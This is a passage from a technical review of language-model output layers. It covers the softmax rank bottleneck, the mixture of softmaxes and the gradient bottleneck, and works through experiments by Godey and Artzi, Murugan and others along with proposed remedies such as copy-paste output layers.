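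This is the best evidence against the rank explanation, but it covers only Penn Treebank, where overfitting is a major problem. Overfitting can't easily explain the mixture's advantage on One Billion Word, where neither model used dropout and the mixture fitted even the training text much better. Yang and colleagues compared the mixture only with softmax on that dataset, so we don't know how well a mixture of contexts would have done.

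Yang and colleagues also chose six passages in which the mixture of softmaxes made better predictions than the mixture of contexts. One was a passage about international politics that stopped at "the south", where the next word was "african". The mixture of softmaxes ranked "africa" and "african" highest, while the mixture of contexts favoured ending the sentence. Parthiban and colleagues repeated the test with more models and found that, for each of the six passages, some low-rank model also had the right word among its top five.

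### How much of the new rank is large

The estimated ranks count every singular value that is too large to be a rounding error. Parthiban and colleagues therefore also counted how many dimensions hold a given share of the squared Frobenius norm. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, 99.9% of the squared norm corresponds to an approximation error of 3.2% of the norm. On Penn Treebank, they found:

| Share of squared norm | Softmax | Generalised sigsoftmax | Mixture of softmaxes |
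|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 52 | 100 | 81 |
| 99.99% | 201 | 559 | 1,521 |
| 99.999% | 306 | 3,456 | 6,428 |

A matrix of rank 81 is therefore within 3.2% of the mixture's matrix, which has an estimated rank of 9,983. They conclude that the usual estimates exaggerate the rank. But overall token frequencies probably account for most of the norm, so the differences between contexts, which the mixture should improve, could be in the small remainder. The mixture, which has the lowest perplexity, also has the highest effective rank at the two stricter levels, so the figures don't rule out some benefit from rank.

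Chang and McCallum accept that the bottleneck theorem alone doesn't explain the mixture's success. They offer a geometric account, in which a mixture can make two words likely without also raising the probability of the words between them. This fits the table of perplexities better than rank does. The increasing functions, which raise the rank but don't change the order of the tokens, improve perplexity only a little. The mixture improves it much more, and it can change which sets of tokens are most likely. The geometric account still doesn't explain the size-matched result, unless cases where this ability helps are too rare in Penn Treebank to matter.

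### Transformers and recent models

There is less evidence from transformers. Chang and McCallum cite a 2021 comparison in which the mixture of softmaxes was one of the few changes to transformer language models that helped. Yang, Luong and colleagues used Mixtape in translation transformers, which scored 43.9 for English to French and 29.3 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An earlier transformer with a mixture of softmaxes had scored 42.1 and 29.5. These systems also differed in other ways, so the scores are weak evidence about the output layers.

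In *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026), each token has a code of several numbers, and the model predicts the code one number at a time instead of scoring the tokens directly. In the main version, the code has four numbers, each with 16,384 possible values. A token's probability is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its four numbers, so its log-probability is a sum of four logits, minus a constant for the context.

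With three billion parameters, the model scored 37.26% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 28.64% for the ordinary transformer. It also scored better on the nine other benchmarks. Xue and colleagues attribute these results mainly to a higher limit on rank, which they put at 8,192, four times the hidden dimension of 2,048.

The design they describe can't reach that rank. The model uses a different hidden state for each of the four numbers, but it makes each one by adding a correction to the one before, and every correction passes through a layer only 64 numbers wide. The corrections at each step therefore span at most 64 dimensions across all contexts. Adding up the three steps gives a limit of

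2,048 + 3 × 64 = 2,240,

which is only 9% above the ordinary limit. If the gain is real, it probably has another cause, such as the different way of representing input tokens or the 73 million extra parameters in the token vectors. The experiment also used only one training run per model, and the ordinary transformer scored lower on LAMBADA with three billion parameters than with one billion (30.41%), so the baseline may have been unusually weak.

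It is unclear whether any current large model uses a mixture of softmaxes, since developers of closed models rarely describe their output layers. The older OpenAI models that Carlini and colleagues measured evidently did not, because their singular values dropped sharply at the hidden dimension, which would not happen with a mixture. Gemma 4's tanh function lets it exceed the strict rank limit, but it can't reorder the tokens because tanh is increasing, and it may add little to the effective rank because tanh is nearly linear for small values.

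The extra computation is one likely reason for developers to avoid mixtures. The output matrix holds about 16% of Qwen3.5-4B's weights, and a mixture of 15 softmaxes would use it 15 times for each token, roughly tripling the total arithmetic. A mixture also might not help with the training problem that Godey and Artzi describe.

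## What happens to training when the output layer is narrowed

A narrow output layer limits what a finished model can express, and it may also make the model harder to train. A useful first step in separating these two effects is an experiment in which no error signal passes back through the layer.

### Narrow layers on frozen models

Godey and colleagues trained new output layers of limited rank on top of the frozen networks of several Pythia models and Llama-7B. Each new matrix was a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so its rank was at most r. They searched for the best learning rate at each rank. In models of every size, the loss rose noticeably only when r fell below about 1,000.

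In this experiment, Godey and colleagues froze the network to keep the hidden states the same and changed only the output layer, so the rise in loss must come from that layer. But the threshold may be too high for models that are narrow from the start. The frozen networks had learned hidden states for a full-width layer, while a network trained with a narrow layer could learn to fit the most useful distinctions into the dimensions it has.

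### Small models that get worse late in training

The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more than is usual for models as small as 14 million parameters. On text from the training set, Godey and colleagues found that the loss of models with up to 410 million parameters (d ≤ 1,024) stops falling and then rises. They call this saturation. For the 160-million-parameter model, they compared the best checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training, with the final one:

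| | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| SciQ accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |

They also fitted a curve to the losses of the larger models and extended it to the smaller ones. The small models' final losses were about 8% above the curve, and their lowest losses were about 4% above it.

The output matrices change at around the same time. In the models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the singular values of W converge during training until they are almost equal. Then one abruptly becomes much larger than the rest. The final hidden states also start to point in nearly the same direction. This may be because the layer uses its dimensions more and more fully until it runs out, and then collapses.

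This evidence is correlational, because small Pythia models have narrow output layers but also fewer parameters and mostly fewer layers, and nobody changed the width alone. The 410-million-parameter model only partly fits the pattern, since its loss also rises but its output matrix doesn't collapse. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they could study saturation only in Pythia, the one suite with enough saved checkpoints. OPT-125M is about the same size as the small Pythia models, but its final hidden states do not point strongly in one direction. A direct test would be to train a small network with a wider output layer and see whether it still saturates.

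### How one training step changes the logits

To argue that the output layer obstructs training, Godey and Artzi apply the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem to the change in the logits during one step of gradient descent. Earlier work applied it to the finished table of log-probabilities.

Let Q be the N × V table of the model's probabilities and P the table of observed next-token frequencies. In one context, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of token i is qᵢ − pᵢ. If context k makes up a share f_k of the training data, the gradient of the loss with respect to all the logits is therefore

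G = F(Q − P),

where F is the diagonal matrix of the shares. If the logits were free parameters, gradient descent would subtract a small multiple of G from them.

But the logits are the product HWᵀ, so training has to change H and W instead. By the chain rule, the gradient for H is GW and the gradient for W is GᵀH. Suppose, as Godey and Artzi do, that the network can move each hidden state freely. With learning rate η, the new logits are

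(H − ηGW)(W − ηGᵀH)ᵀ = HWᵀ − η(GWWᵀ + HHᵀG) + η²GWHᵀG.

To first order in η, the logits change by a multiple of GWWᵀ + HHᵀG. The first term has rank at most d because W is a factor, and the second because H is a factor, so the change has rank at most 2d.

The ideal change, G, usually has a much higher rank. Each of its rows adds up to zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so its rank is at most V − 1. To show that it comes close to this limit, Godey and Artzi consider contexts that have only one observed next token. If m different tokens each appear as the only continuation of some context, we can take one such context for each token and keep only those m rows and m columns of Q − P. Each diagonal entry is q − 1, which is negative, and the others are positive probabilities. If m < V, each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the others in its row, because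 the model also gives some probability to the tokens left out. A matrix with this property is invertible, so Q − P has rank at least m. If m = V, the rank is V − 1.

Most tokens probably do follow some context as its only continuation, since nearly all long contexts occur once. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, any matrix D of rank at most 2d then satisfies

‖D − G‖_F ≥ √(σ_{2d+1}(G)² + σ_{2d+2}(G)² + …).

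Rescaling D doesn't help, so no learning rate makes the actual change match the ideal one. The printed proposition uses Q − P in place of G and requires m > d, but the bound is guaranteed to be positive only if m > 2d.

### What the second bound leaves out

The logit matrices before and after a step each have rank at most d, so their difference has rank at most 2d. This limit holds exactly, not only to first order, and it also applies to the difference between an untrained model and a fully trained one. It has little to do with gradient descent, and would apply even to an ideal optimiser that jumped to the best possible model in one step.

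An update can differ greatly from G and still be the best one available. Consider the earlier example of a layer with d = 1 and token weights 0, 1, …, V − 1, which can produce a probability table P of rank V. Suppose P gives the true probabilities and all the hidden states start at zero, so that the model gives every token the same probability. Then Q − P has rank V − 1, and the bound is positive for any V above 3. But changing only the hidden states, each a single number, makes every prediction exact.

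The bound also doesn't show that the mismatch is large. Godey and Artzi recognise this, so they measured the singular values of G for Pythia-1B. In batches of up to 500,000 tokens, fewer than 1,000 components captured 70% of the gradient, but capturing 99.9% took as many as 30,000. Pythia-1B has d = 2,048, so the theorem allows an update of rank 4,096, which could in principle capture most of G.

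Much of the remaining rank is likely to be sampling noise. The row of P for a context that occurs once is one-hot, whatever the true distribution. If y is this row and p is now the true distribution, the average squared length of q − y is

‖q − p‖² + (1 − Σpᵢ²).

Only the first term measures the model's error. In the toy model for "The cat slept on the", the two terms are 0.031 and 0.656, so 95% of the expected squared norm is noise that would remain even if the model were perfect. Godey and Artzi's proof that batch gradients stay high-rank near convergence depends on the same effect. The model's predictions approach the frequencies in the whole dataset, but each batch contains only a few of the possible continuations.

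### The 95–99% of the gradient that is lost

The network below the output layer receives GW. For one context, this is Wᵀg, where g is that context's row of the gradient G, written as a column. Any part of g perpendicular to all d columns of W contributes nothing to this product. Godey and Artzi measured the perpendicular part on 10,000 web documents for models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. Its norm was about 95–99% of the norm of g. The cosine similarity between g and the remaining part was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

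These two results express the same measurement. The squares of the lost and surviving shares of the norm add up to 1, so the cosine, which equals the surviving share, is √(1 − lost²). A loss of 95% corresponds to a cosine of 0.31, and a loss of 99% to 0.14. The surviving part has 14–31% of the norm, not the 1–5% you would get by subtracting the loss from 100%.

For comparison, a random d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space keeps, on average, a fraction d/V of a vector's squared norm, because each of V perpendicular directions is expected to carry an equal share and the subspace spans d of them. It therefore keeps about √(d/V) of the norm.

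| Model | d | V | Share of norm kept | Share of norm lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.12 | 99.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 50,304 | 0.20 | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.18 | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 0.25 | 96.8% |

These figures fall within the ranges that Godey and Artzi report for trained models, so the main result follows almost entirely from the shapes of the matrices. It would be about the same if W had never been trained. During the training of OLMo2-1B, the loss of gradient stayed nearly constant while the model improved. In *Gradient Bottleneck*, the model card for their trained models, Godey and Artzi agree that W behaves like a random projection. They see this as a failure, because a W aimed at the gradient's main directions would keep much more of it.

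But the lost part of the gradient describes only changes in the logits that no hidden state can produce. With W fixed, a change δ in the hidden state changes the logits by Wδ and the loss, to first order, by g·Wδ = (Wᵀg)·δ. The backpropagated gradient Wᵀg therefore gives the exact first-order effect of every possible change to the hidden state. In the toy model, the layer loses 68% of the norm of q − p, yet moving the hidden state alone removes 95% of the KL divergence.

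Godey and Artzi also moved the logits of 1,024 tokens the same distance in two directions, along the full gradient and along the direction that the hidden states allow, and compared the resulting losses. The full gradient reduced the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently. However, that update sets the logits separately for each context, which amounts to memorising which token came next. A model that has to predict new text from shared parameters could not train this way.

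The paper's token-level examples are easier to interpret. In the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the feedback for "May" also raises other months, as well as "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". Raising other months seems useful, since they would also make sense there, but raising "Mayhem" does not, and is a more plausible example of harm than the lost norm.

### Eight models with the same network

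The main evidence that narrowing the output layer slows real training comes from eight two-billion-parameter models trained by Godey and Artzi. All eight had the same six-layer network of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. As in the frozen experiments, Godey and Artzi limited the rank of the output matrix by writing it as a product, but this time they trained the whole model, on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

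| Rank of output matrix | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 407 |
| 64 | 45.2% | 130 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73.2 |
| 256 | 49.1% | 47.9 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37.3 |

The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about one-sixteenth as many as the rank-32 model needed. This ratio compares the two extremes, and no language model in ordinary use has an output layer of rank 32. Most of the improvement in the benchmarks came before rank 1,024, although validation loss kept falling with each increase in rank up to 4,096.

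An output matrix of lower rank limits the predictions as well as the gradients, so the design doesn't support the model card's claim that any gap in performance is "attributable to the gradient bottleneck alone". In the frozen experiments, where no gradient passes back, the limit on predictions is enough to raise the loss at ranks below about 1,000. The gaps at ranks above 1,024 are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for a training problem, but they are much smaller.

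### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi invented a language called SpamLang to separate the two limits. Each sequence is one symbol, drawn at random from V symbols and repeated to the end. The result on the most likely token implies that any layer with d ≥ 2 can predict these sequences almost perfectly, so if a model fails to learn them, the cause must be training.

They trained transformers with d = 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, on 41 million tokens. The models learned the language easily at small V and less well as V grew. At V = 131,072, none of the learning rates they tried worked. Using the same vectors for input and output tokens made little difference.

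Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, offers a simpler explanation. Godey and Artzi calculate that each symbol occurs about 300 times even in the largest vocabulary, but each sequence has 64 copies of the same symbol. The number of separate sequences per symbol is much smaller:

| V | Sequences per symbol |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 625 |
| 16,384 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 4.9 |

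A larger vocabulary leaves the model with fewer independent examples of each symbol. Murugan tested how much this matters with a very simple model that had to learn a fixed, shuffled pairing of symbols. With 128 predictions per symbol in both cases, the model reached 100% accuracy with sequences of length 1 and 27% with sequences of length 64, which provide only two independent examples per symbol.

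This experiment shows that repetition can be a poor substitute for new examples, but it doesn't establish what happens in SpamLang. A model has to learn a shuffled pairing one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer could learn a general rule for copying. The obvious test is to increase V while keeping the number of sequences per symbol fixed.

An independent experiment is consistent with Murugan's. In *small llms have a big problem*, theadamcolton trained a model on SpamLang to predict the binary digits of each token's number, so it didn't need a separate output for every token. It learned the pattern completely within 20,000 steps, even though only 38% of the tokens appeared in training, while an ordinary model did far worse. However, the ordinary model's output layer had no examples from which to learn vectors for the missing tokens, whatever happened to the gradient.

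### Narrowing only the gradient

Murugan also tried to separate the two limits in models of real text. One model predicted with the full output matrix W and updated it as usual, but the gradient for the hidden state passed through the best lower-rank approximation of W, rescaled to the usual size. Murugan compared this with a model whose output matrix itself had the lower rank. The table gives the increase in validation loss over ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

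| Text units | d | Rank | Only the gradient narrowed | Whole layer narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes | 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes | 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Tokens (V = 8,192) | 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Narrowing only the gradient did harm, but in the token model it did only about a third as much as narrowing the whole layer. This is good evidence that the comparison of eight models can't isolate a training problem. Murugan's intervention doesn't fully isolate one either, because it sends back an inexact gradient, and the inexactness alone may do harm. A real narrow layer sends back the exact gradient of its own loss.

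Murugan also points out that the part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden state still trains W, because W's gradient, GᵀH, uses all of G. This part is therefore "lost" only to the layers below. In the byte model, removing it from the updates to W raised the loss by 0.63 nats, more than any other change in the study.

In another of Murugan's tests, adding up to 3,840 output classes that were never correct raised the byte model's V/d from 8 to as much as 128 but left its loss almost unchanged. This test is less convincing, because a model can soon learn to give such classes almost no probability, and they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

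The study's main weakness is scale. Its largest model has 2.26 million parameters and was trained on 1.23 million tokens, so its results can't rule out a serious effect in models roughly a thousand times larger.

### Attempts at a remedy

If the lost part of the gradient were useful, sending more of it to the network should speed up training. Godey and Artzi tried three methods: pushing the columns of W closer to perpendicular, penalising the mismatch between the actual and ideal changes in the logits, and replacing Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix in the backward pass. All three slowed training. Murugan tried several additional routes for the gradient, including one that tracked its largest recent directions, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

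The higher-rank output layers described earlier don't remove the limit either. Godey and Artzi note that any differentiable function that turns a hidden state of d numbers into logits has a derivative of rank at most d.

*Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) changes how training updates W. Its rule limits how far one update can shift the log-odds between any two tokens, but doesn't make training through the layer any faster. In models with 190 to 640 million parameters, the rule made the final updates 45 to 60 times smaller by a related measure, but the loss was 0.006 to 0.015 nats higher than with the standard optimiser, AdamW.

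The most successful proposal so far is in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, also by Godey and Artzi. They add a second output layer that scores the earlier positions in the context instead of the tokens in the vocabulary. This layer's probability for a token is the sum of its probabilities for the positions where that token occurs, and the model learns how to weight this distribution against the usual one. There are far fewer positions than vocabulary tokens, so the gradient through the new layer keeps much more of its norm, up to 85% near the start of a text.

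They trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. At that size, models with the new layer and ordinary attention reached the standard version's final loss 1.25 times faster, and those whose attention covers only the last 256 tokens did so twice as fast. The new layer also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, where the standard model reached only 34% accuracy. But a layer that can point to an earlier token doesn't need to learn each symbol separately, so this result fits Murugan's explanation too.

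Two further experiments test whether the gradient is responsible. In a 135-million-parameter model, the new layer lowered the loss by 0.031 nats. When Godey and Artzi stopped its gradient from reaching the rest of the network, the gain fell to 0.008 nats. In models that predict bytes, where V is smaller than d and so the output layer loses nothing, the new layer gave no improvement.

The gradient bottleneck predicts both results, but they have other possible explanations. Blocking the gradient also stops the network from learning hidden states suited to copying, which would weaken any new output layer. Copying single bytes may be less useful than copying whole tokens. The models also improved on tokens they were very unlikely to copy, which suggests that the rest of the network had learned more. That could be because it received a better gradient, or because the new layer had taken over some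 of its work. The networks devoted fewer attention heads to copying (4 compared with 13 to 15 in one test), which fits the second explanation.
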